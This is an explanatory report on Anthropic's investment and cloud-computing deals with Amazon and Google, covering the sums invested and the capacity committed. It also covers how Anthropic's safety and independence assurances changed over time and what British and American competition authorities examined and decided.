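# Anthropic's investment and computing deals with Amazon and Google: announcements, assurances and scrutiny

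## What did Amazon and Google invest, and what did Anthropic agree to buy?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity (Anthropic, 2026). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Policy both matter for its dealings with investors. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, under rights it has held since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The policy sets out the tests and safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable.

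Since 2023, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rented it the computers that run Claude. Both also compete with Anthropic by selling their own models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

### Why a seller of computing capacity also invests

A developer trains a large model on many thousands of specialized chips running together, then needs more chips to answer users' requests. It pays for much of this computing before the revenue comes in. Even in the third quarter of 2026, when its sales were growing fast, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure against revenue of $16.96 billion. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that this was about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue.

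Few companies can supply capacity on that scale, and those that can also have cash to invest. The cloud company pays for shares, or for notes that later become shares. Anthropic spends much of its cash renting the cloud company's data centers, usually under a multiyear contract. Some of the investment therefore returns to the cloud company as sales, and the cloud company still holds the shares. Anthropic gets capacity before its own customers have paid for it.

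Amazon and Google get more from these deals than payment for computing. Amazon designs the Trainium chip and Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), both of which compete with the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. When a leading laboratory trains on one of these chips, other buyers have good evidence that it works. Both companies also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

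Some of the money Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic returns to them as payment for computing. But in the largest Amazon deal, Anthropic promised to spend at least four times what Amazon offered to invest, so most of that spending has to be funded by customers or other investors.

### From Google to Amazon

Google's deal came before Amazon's. In February 2023, Anthropic announced that it had selected Google Cloud as its cloud provider and would train and run its systems on Google's GPU and TPU clusters. The announcement did not mention an investment, but press reports that month described one of about $300 million.

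Seven months later, in September 2023, Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. A minority stake is less than half of the company and does not by itself determine voting rights. Amazon invested $1.25 billion at once and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, using convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares under agreed conditions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". Anthropic would use AWS chips "in addition to existing solutions", so Google kept Anthropic as a customer but was no longer its main cloud provider.

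In October 2023, the press reported that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic. According to court papers that came to light in March 2025, Google had invested more than $3 billion in total and owned 14 percent of the company. The two sums reported in 2023 add up to at most about $2.3 billion, which implies that Google invested at least once more in between.

Amazon doubled its commitment in November 2024 with another $4 billion. Anthropic now called AWS its "primary cloud and training partner", a title that added building new models to hosting existing ones. Amazon paid the $4 billion in installments. A summary of Amazon's quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025) lists $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and a planned $1.4 billion in the fourth, which leaves about $1.3 billion for other installments.

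### The work on Trainium, and Project Rainier

Under the November 2024 agreement, Anthropic's engineers also work with Annapurna Labs, the AWS unit that develops Amazon's Trainium chips. They write kernels, small programs that directly control how a chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two matrices, and contribute to Neuron, the AWS software used to run models on Trainium. They also help develop later generations of the chip.

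Without well-tuned software, a new chip runs far below its theoretical speed, and Nvidia had a head start of many years in writing that software. Amazon got skilled labor from its most demanding customer. Anthropic got a chip better suited to its models, but also code of little use elsewhere, which makes leaving more expensive.

The largest product of this cooperation is Project Rainier, a computing cluster that AWS built for Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic described it as hundreds of thousands of AI chips across several data centers in the United States. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

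Anthropic's announcements don't define "primary" or specify what share of its training or spending must go to AWS, and the title has never meant exclusive. The October 2025 post that called Amazon its primary training partner and cloud provider also announced an order for up to one million of Google's TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. (The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity that data centers draw; a gigawatt, or a billion watts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic presented its use of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs as a deliberate strategy. By November 2026, on the figures Sean reports, it had committed to a larger minimum spend with Google than with Amazon, over a shorter period, which makes "primary" hard to take at face value as a description of where its money goes.

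### April 2026

Demand for Claude then rose faster than Anthropic could serve it. The company's run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Anthropic admitted that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability at peak hours. It announced three deals in under three weeks.

On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity starting in 2027. The Next Web (2026) put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the one gigawatt already due in 2026.

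The Amazon deal followed about two weeks later. Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on AWS technologies, for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The commitment covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips and Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors, with an option to buy later generations. Nearly one gigawatt was to come online by the end of 2026, some of it within three months. Anthropic was short of capacity, so this early supply may have mattered more than the ten-year total.

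Google's deal came on April 24. Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic, that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*, Google Cloud would also provide 5 gigawatts of computing capacity over five years and might add several more.

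The investor pays the "up to" portions only if stated targets are met. The contracts became public in October 2026 with Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can make its $30 billion depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's money depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the thresholds in both cases.

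### One Google deal or two?

The 3.5 gigawatts and five gigawatts in April's two Google announcements very probably overlap, so adding them to get about 8.5 gigawatts would overstate the total. Invezz's *Alphabet plans up to $40B investment in Anthropic* (2026) describes the second agreement as an expansion of the collaboration with Broadcom announced earlier that month. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's May 28 list of its recent computing agreements (2026), which includes only one with Google, for five gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity "with Google and Broadcom". Anthropic was trying to impress investors, so it would probably have included a separate 3.5 gigawatts if there had been one.

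It is less clear how much capacity the second announcement added. The one gigawatt for 2026 and the 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 already total 4.5, so as little as half a gigawatt of the five could be new. The Next Web supports that reading because it counts up to one million Ironwood chips within the five gigawatts, the same number of TPUs as in the October 2025 order. But Anthropic's May post called all five gigawatts next-generation, and Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, was already on offer in 2025. If the post is exact, the five gigawatts exclude the 2026 capacity, and the second announcement added about 1.5 gigawatts.

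Sean reports that the amended S-1 of November 2 lists a Google hosting contract, signed in March 2026 and amended through October, and further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

| Date | Investor or supplier | Paid at once | Conditional sum | Computing terms | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Google | About $300 million | – | Google Cloud becomes cloud provider | Anthropic (cloud); press reports (money) |
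| Sept 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Up to $2.75 billion, paid March 2024 | AWS becomes primary cloud provider | Anthropic |
| Oct 2023 | Google | – | Up to $2 billion in all | – | Press reports |
| Nov 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion, in installments to late 2025 | – | AWS becomes primary cloud and training partner | Anthropic |
| Oct 2025 | Google | – | – | Up to one million TPUs; over 1 GW in 2026 | Anthropic |
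| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom | – | – | Multiple GW of TPUs from 2027 | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Over $100 billion of AWS spending in ten years; up to 5 GW | Anthropic |
| April 24, 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | 5 GW over five years, overlapping with April 6 | Anthropic, through Bloomberg Law |
| Nov 20, 2026 | Google | About $10 billion, drawn from the April conditional sum | – | – | Anthropic |

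### The price of the April shares

Both April investments valued Anthropic at $350 billion, which Bloomberg Law notes was also its February valuation "not including the recent money raised". Quartz (2026) gives the February valuation as $380 billion, which includes that money. Both figures describe the same price per share, so Amazon and Google did not get a discount on what other investors had paid two months earlier.

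According to press reports in April, other investors were offering to buy in at a valuation of more than $800 billion, roughly double the one at which Amazon and Google invested that month. On May 28, Anthropic closed its $65 billion Series H at $965 billion, including the new money. It is hard to establish whether the April price was a favor to two suppliers with scarce chips, but Amazon's accounts suggest a more ordinary explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) found that Amazon recorded $5 billion of its 2026 purchases as Series G stock, the class Anthropic had sold in February, so the April money looks like a late addition to that round. Even so, the chance to join two months late at the old price was valuable.

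Amazon got no such terms when it next invested, putting $5 billion into the Series H round. By then, a share in Anthropic cost more than twice as much as in April.

### Announced sums and money paid

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic as of June 30, 2026. EconoTimes traced the figure to Amazon's second-quarter report, which lists $8 billion in convertible notes, $5 billion in Series G stock and $5 billion in Series H stock. The Series H purchase came out of the $20 billion conditional sum, leaving $15 billion. Several reports have attributed the $18 billion figure to Amazon's latest quarterly filing, but Amazon has since published its third-quarter report. Lichtenberg still put the total at about $18 billion on November 19.

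Google had paid about $23 billion before Anthropic went public, by Lichtenberg's count. About $3 billion of that dates from before 2026 and $10 billion from April. The other $10 billion seems to have gone into the May round. Anthropic reported that this round included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies), $5 billion of it from Amazon. Zinner's figures are consistent with this, since they show $20 billion of Google's $30 billion conditional sum still outstanding just before the listing.

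Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The next day the company closed a private sale of $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to seven companies at the public price of $83 a share. Google bought about $10 billion of them, and Amazon bought none. Google's purchase counted toward its April promise, as Zinner explains, and halved what remained of it.

After that closing, Amazon had announced investments of up to $33 billion and paid $18 billion. Google had announced or disclosed about $43 billion and paid about $33 billion. Together they had paid Anthropic about $51 billion of a potential $76 billion or so, and the other $25 billion still depended on targets.

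These figures are a poor guide to what the holdings are worth. Lichtenberg estimates Amazon's 14.6 percent at about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent at about $147 billion, based on a price of $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Amazon's figure excludes notes that a contractual cap on its stake has so far kept from converting.

The convertible notes largely explain why Amazon, which paid in little more than half as much as Google, holds the more valuable stake. The November buyers had committed a fixed number of dollars, so a higher share price bought them fewer shares. Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares, 1.84 billion according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, so Amazon gains from every rise in the price. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that on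 September 30 Amazon carried the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion.

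## What did the announcements promise about safety and independence?

Anthropic published six posts about its main deals with Amazon and Google: two in 2023, one each in 2024 and 2025, and two in April 2026. Only the September 2023 post, which announced Amazon's first investment, explained how Anthropic would stay in charge of its own decisions and test its models. The other five contained little or nothing on either subject.

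### The assurances of September 2023

When Anthropic announced Amazon's investment, the arrangements it pointed to were very new. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect on September 19, less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic had written the Long-Term Benefit Trust into its corporate charter that year.

The post contains five assurances. Three are statements of fact: Amazon would take a minority stake, Anthropic's governance structure "remains unchanged", and the Trust was "continuing to guide Anthropic in accordance with our Responsible Scaling Policy". Anthropic also committed to testing new models before deploying them, as the policy outlined, and said Amazon had committed to promoting and implementing "safety best practices" on Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use Claude and other models.

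Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Amazon announced how much it was investing but not what share of Anthropic it would own, and as late as 2025 Siegler, in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, was trying to estimate that share from the size of Google's stake. Anthropic was a private company, so the public knew about its governance mainly from its own description. Readers could see whether Anthropic published test results, but not how well it had run the tests. The Bedrock pledge was the hardest to check, because neither company defined the practices it covered, and Anthropic's later posts about Amazon don't mention it again.

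The pledge is also missing from Amazon's release of the same day. Amazon repeated that it would have a "minority ownership position" and recalled the voluntary safety commitments that both companies had made at the White House in July. It left out the Trust and the scaling policy, the safeguards described in Anthropic's post. But it included two things Anthropic had promised in return, which also bear on its independence and which Anthropic's post omitted: Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS, and it had made a "long-term commitment" to offer AWS customers future generations of its models.

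### How the wording changed

| Post | Investor's role | Corporate governance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023, Google Cloud | Not mentioned | Nothing | Claude draws on research into "safe, steerable AI" |
| Sept 2023, Amazon | Minority stake | Structure unchanged; Trust continues to guide Anthropic | Tests before deployment; safety practices on Bedrock; White House commitments |
| Nov 2024, Amazon | "Minority investor" | Nothing | Customers' training data stays secure within AWS |
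| Oct 2025, Google Cloud | Not mentioned | Nothing | More computing for testing, alignment research and responsible deployment |
| April 6, 2026, Google and Broadcom | Not mentioned | Nothing | Nothing |
| April 20, 2026, Amazon | Past and new investment, without the word "minority" | Nothing | Nothing |

By November 2024, Anthropic was using "safety" more narrowly, to mean protecting customers' data, which any cloud company would promise, rather than addressing the dangers of the models themselves. In October 2025 it returned to those dangers in one sentence, writing that the new chips would "also power more thorough testing, alignment research, and responsible deployment at scale" (alignment research tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend). It did not say how much of the capacity would go to that work.

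The April 2026 posts are about demand, revenue and capacity, and neither text contains the word "safety". On April 6, Anthropic (2026) argued that running Claude on three kinds of chip gives customers "greater resilience". This is the closest either post comes to discussing independence, and it concerns supply rather than control. In the Amazon post two weeks later, Anthropic used "governance" once, to refer to its customers' own rules for using software.

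Most of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic covered these subjects elsewhere, in a post on the Trust, announcements of new directors, and a web page that records every change to the scaling policy. Readers don't usually expect a notice about chip supply to explain who elects the board. Safety language was also more fashionable in 2023, the year of the White House commitments and the first international AI safety summit, and Amazon and Google filled their announcements with it too.

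The timing is harder to excuse. The April 2026 deals tied Anthropic to its suppliers far more closely than the 2023 deal had, and they came within two months of a complete rewrite of the scaling policy. Readers had good reason to ask whether the 2023 assurances still held. Anthropic had published the answer elsewhere, so it probably was not trying to hide it, but it left readers to connect the new policy with the new deals themselves.

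### How Google's stake became public

Anthropic announced each of Amazon's commitments from 2023 to April 2026 in its own posts. It treated Google's money differently from the start, presenting Google Cloud only as a supplier in February 2023. Google Cloud (2023) cited "shared values around safe and beneficial development of AI" but didn't mention an investment either. The *Financial Times* revealed Google's stake of roughly 10 percent, and Fortune (2023) relayed its report the next day.

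Anthropic did name Google as an investor three months later, in May 2023, when it listed Google among the participants in its $450 million Series C funding round without giving Google's share. The size and terms of Google's holding were secret, though the investment itself never was.

In November 2023, weeks after the press had reported a further Google investment of up to $2 billion, Google and Anthropic announced an expanded partnership. Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) does not mention the investment, but its subtitle promises "important new collaborations on AI safety standards". The release gives few details of these collaborations. Both companies had attended the safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and both worked with two industry bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons. Under AI security, Google mostly listed its own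 security products that Anthropic now used, such as one that detects errors in how a cloud account is set up. The release has more safety language than Anthropic's September post on Amazon, but it contains no promise specific enough for either company to break.

The terms of Google's investment became public in March 2025, through papers Anthropic had filed in an antitrust case against Google. *The New York Times*, quoted in Gruber (2026), wrote that Google had kept its stakes in start-ups secret "to preserve its competitive edge". According to Data Center Dynamics, the papers showed that Google could not raise its 14 percent stake above 15 percent, and had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Google was due to invest another $750 million that September through convertible debt.

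These terms supported Anthropic's claim to independence better than anything in its posts. Google seems to have had more reason than Anthropic to hide them. The official court documents were redacted, and according to Siegler, Anthropic's lawyers sent the newspaper the full version. Still, Anthropic didn't mention Google's shareholding in October 2025, when it announced an order for up to a million of Google's chips. By then the 14 percent stake was public, and the $750 million had fallen due the month before.

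Anthropic does not appear to have published a post about Google's April 2026 investment. Bloomberg Law and Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) both attribute the terms to what Anthropic said that Friday, which suggests it gave reporters a statement. Four days earlier, Anthropic had announced Amazon's smaller investment on its own website.

### The Trust and the board

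The claim that the Trust was "continuing to guide" Anthropic in 2023 was generous. Anthropic said the trustees' right to choose directors would grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. It expected the board to make the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy", which could easily include a deal with a cloud supplier. Amazon's investment may have left this structure unchanged, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

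For more than two years after the first Amazon deal, the directors chosen by the Trust could not outvote the others. When Anthropic announced Chris Liddell's appointment, its board had six members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and three others. By early May 2026 the Trust had also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which Anthropic said gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority. Anthropic therefore met its four-year deadline about a year early, but for some two and a half years its assurance to Amazon's critics and customers had no such majority behind it.

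The scaling policy gives the Trust a fairly small role. Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the dangers its models pose, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. But the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a model goes ahead. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if their case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models create similar risks anyway. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy, but does not need its consent.

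### Testing before release

In 2023 Anthropic promised tests "as outlined in this policy", so the promise depended on what the policy required. Anthropic's record in the first year was good but imperfect. Outsiders know about the shortfalls only because Anthropic reported them in October 2024, and its policy page still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

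The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below set danger thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before deploying it.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluations of every publicly deployed model. It also requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. The policy does not require Anthropic to test every new model before release, so a modest upgrade could reach the public months before a Risk Report covers it.

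Anthropic does more than this minimum. It releases new models with system cards, which describe their abilities and test results, and handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. It therefore seems to be keeping its 2023 promise to test in practice, although its written commitment to do so has become weaker.

A bigger change concerns what happens when a test goes badly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what it had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was pressing ahead without equivalent ones, and that Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had. Even so, they conclude that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

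To explain the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic did not mention its investors or suppliers. They may not have influenced the decision, but a company with tens of billions of dollars of computing on order also has a financial reason not to promise to stop.

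Outsiders can now check more than they could in 2023. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic permanently opened its safety practices to outside evaluators in September 2026. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has access similar to an employee's. Chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged why this was needed, writing of Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball, 2026, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

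On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic did this nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, and while its spending obligations to Amazon and Google were in force. The pause is the best evidence so far that the deals have not forced Anthropic to keep releasing models. But the news is less than a week old, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", so Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses.

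## What did competition authorities examine, and what did they decide?

Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal documents that companies keep private, so they could check Anthropic's independence far better than readers of its posts. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed both partnerships in 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied them, and the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Neither partnership changed as a result, and none of the three authorities ruled on whether the deals harm competition.

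### How the British test works

The CMA may investigate a deal's effects on competition only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation". It first asks whether two businesses have "ceased to be distinct" by coming under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control, material influence, is enough, and an investor can have it without voting rights. The CMA looks at whether the investor can influence the other company's commercial policy, including its strategy and goals. Board seats can give an investor that power, as can a supply contract or loan on which the other company depends.

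The CMA then asks whether the deal is big enough in the UK to qualify for review. In 2024 a deal qualified if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some kind of goods or services in the UK. This share-of-supply test is flexible because the CMA can define those goods or services in many ways. If the CMA refers a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, it must do so within four months of the deal's completion, or of learning the material facts if that comes later.

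Both Anthropic partnerships fell outside the CMA's powers, but for different reasons.

| Question | Amazon, September 27, 2024 | Google, November 19, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence over Anthropic? | Not decided | No |
| UK turnover above £70 million? | No | No |
| 25 percent share of supply? | No | Not decided |
| Outcome | No power to investigate further | No power to investigate further |

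### The Amazon decision

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sent Amazon its first questions on April 8, 2024, within two weeks of Amazon's announcement that it had completed its $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Ten days later, Amazon disclosed rights that neither company had mentioned in its announcements. According to the full text of the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise its own concerns about them.

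Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time. This right appears in the separate summary of the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, but the CMA redacted it from the full text, along with other material the companies considered confidential. The right is weaker than a veto, because Anthropic could still sell to someone else, but it could deter other bidders, who would know that Amazon had a chance to outbid them.

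The CMA noted that a contract to supply a developer with computing, or to distribute its models, can give a company material influence if the developer becomes so dependent that the company can shape its commercial policy. Consultation rights like Amazon's could also contribute to such influence. Amazon consistently denied having it.

The CMA then left the question open because the partnership was too small in Britain. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also collected information from both companies and third parties and tried several ways of defining and measuring share of supply, but none gave a share of 25 percent or more.

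The partnership fell below the size thresholds for review, so the CMA would have reached the same result even if Amazon had considerable influence over Anthropic. The decision is therefore not a finding that Amazon lacked influence. It does establish that Amazon held more than the passive minority stake its announcement suggested.

### The Google decision

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) learned of Google's rights while investigating Amazon. These rights were in a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main investment contracts. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the letter in October 2022, four months before they announced their cloud partnership. Like Amazon, Google could consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues.

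This time the CMA did decide whether Google had material influence over Anthropic, and found that it did not. It first considered Google's position as a shareholder. Google's shares carried no votes, and its convertible notes would convert into more non-voting shares. Google also had no right to a board seat. Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had ever worked at Google.

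The CMA thought Google's consultation rights could in principle be a concern, but it was less worried about them in practice because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests might conflict with Google's. It found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google when it set its commercial policy. The CMA also considered whether Google's standing in the industry might give its advice unusual weight, but Amazon and other shareholders also had expertise.

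On supply, the CMA concluded that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, customers could buy Claude through Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors. The CMA also checked internal documents, because it considered that a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract. The documents showed a great deal of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters. No term in the computing, distribution or funding contracts gave Google material influence, such as a requirement that Anthropic get Google's consent before acting.

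The CMA's finding on Google is much better evidence of Anthropic's independence than the company's own assurances, because the CMA read the contracts and a large volume of internal documents. But its reasoning relied heavily on Amazon's role as the larger supplier and another expert investor. The same argument would be weaker in Amazon's case, since Google was the secondary supplier, and the CMA never addressed that difference.

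Both decisions were also soon out of date. The CMA wrote that it had no jurisdiction over Google's partnership "in its current form". Three days later, Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in Anthropic and became its primary training partner, changes that neither decision covered.

### What the FTC learned from its study

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results on January 17, 2025, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, and the study did not decide any case.

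The staff also withheld many company names to protect confidential information. A finding about "at least one" partnership could therefore refer only to Microsoft's with OpenAI. But Anthropic was part of two of the three partnerships, so a finding about "multiple" partnerships must apply to Amazon's deal, Google's deal or both. Two such findings are that multiple partnerships restricted how the developer could work with other cloud providers or companies, and that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code.

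The cloud companies held large financial interests in the developers and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to share in revenue or to receive preferential treatment. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud. Such a clause limits a developer's commercial freedom without giving the investor a vote. Some of the companies had also recognized in internal documents that the cloud company might one day buy the developer outright.

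**Required spending.** According to press reports cited by the staff, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment, and at least $3 billion with Google. The staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might reduce the cloud company's potential losses. One cloud company had reasoned internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. Another had said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate decisions, but the staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked.

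**Switching costs.** A developer that leaves its cloud partner may still owe it years of minimum spending. It may also have to rewrite software, because code that directly controls one company's chips often won't run on another's. Amazon's Neuron software, for example, worked only with Amazon's chips. The staff cited OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, which still seemed to be under way 17 months after the companies announced it. Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip reduces its risk of being tied to one supplier, though its work on Amazon's Trainium chips adds to that risk.

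**Sensitive information.** At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one could use the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need. Even an investor with no control over Anthropic's decisions could use such information to compete with it.

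In return, the developers got engineering help, computing discounts and access to the cloud companies' customers. The staff gathered evidence only from the five companies involved, so the study can't establish whether the deals were good for competition. In a blog post published with the report, the FTC listed open questions, including how the cloud companies share information between the teams that invest, sell computing and build competing models.

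### The commissioners' disagreement

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the report. Lina Khan, then the chair, drew a firmer conclusion than the staff. She said in the agency's press release that the report showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

Two commissioners objected to the chapter on possible effects, which covers switching costs and the competitive use of sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he supported publishing the facts about the deals, and he wanted the FTC to make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a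 competitive threat.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection. She also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers restrict what the public can say or read.

Ferguson was right that the staff had not shown any harm to competition, and they said so themselves. His objection applies less to the findings about contracts and information, most of which appear in the earlier chapter he accepted. Three days after the report came out, he replaced Khan as chair.

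### The attempt to make Google sell

The Justice Department came closer than any other authority to breaking up one of the partnerships, in a case over Google's search business. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in online search and search advertising. In November, the department and a group of states proposed remedies that included barring Google from owning any interest in various kinds of rival, including any "rival query-based AI product". Claude fits that description, so the proposal would have required Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

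The department argued that people might increasingly ask AI models the questions they used to type into a search engine, and that Google could extend its search monopoly into this new market if it owned part of the companies behind those models. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected that the court had condemned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, and that owning shares in another company was a different kind of conduct. It said the remedy should have covered only exclusive deals.

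Anthropic asked the court not to force Google to sell its investment in the company. Mintz (2025), a law firm, quotes a February 2025 filing by an unnamed "AI company" whose position matches Anthropic's. That company argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and seriously affect its ability to develop new products. It said the sale would also help much larger rivals, "creating the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to prevent. The Reuters story *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case* (Godoy, 2025) and a longer version of it reported that Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

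The argument plainly served Anthropic's interests, but it was plausible. A buyer who knows that Google has to sell can demand a discount, and a low price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money from anyone else. The argument also complicates Anthropic's claim to independence, because Anthropic told a court that it would suffer serious harm if one minority shareholder had to sell its stake. It does not contradict the CMA's finding, since an investor can matter a great deal to a company's finances without directing its decisions.

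On March 7, 2025, the Department of Justice dropped the demand. It explained in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that new evidence pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It remained worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead. The change of administration in January may have played a part, but the department had not become more lenient toward Google in general, since it still demanded that Google sell the Chrome browser.

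In its court papers for the case, Anthropic also put Google's stake at 14 percent, capped at 15 percent. Britain's CMA had redacted the size of the stake.

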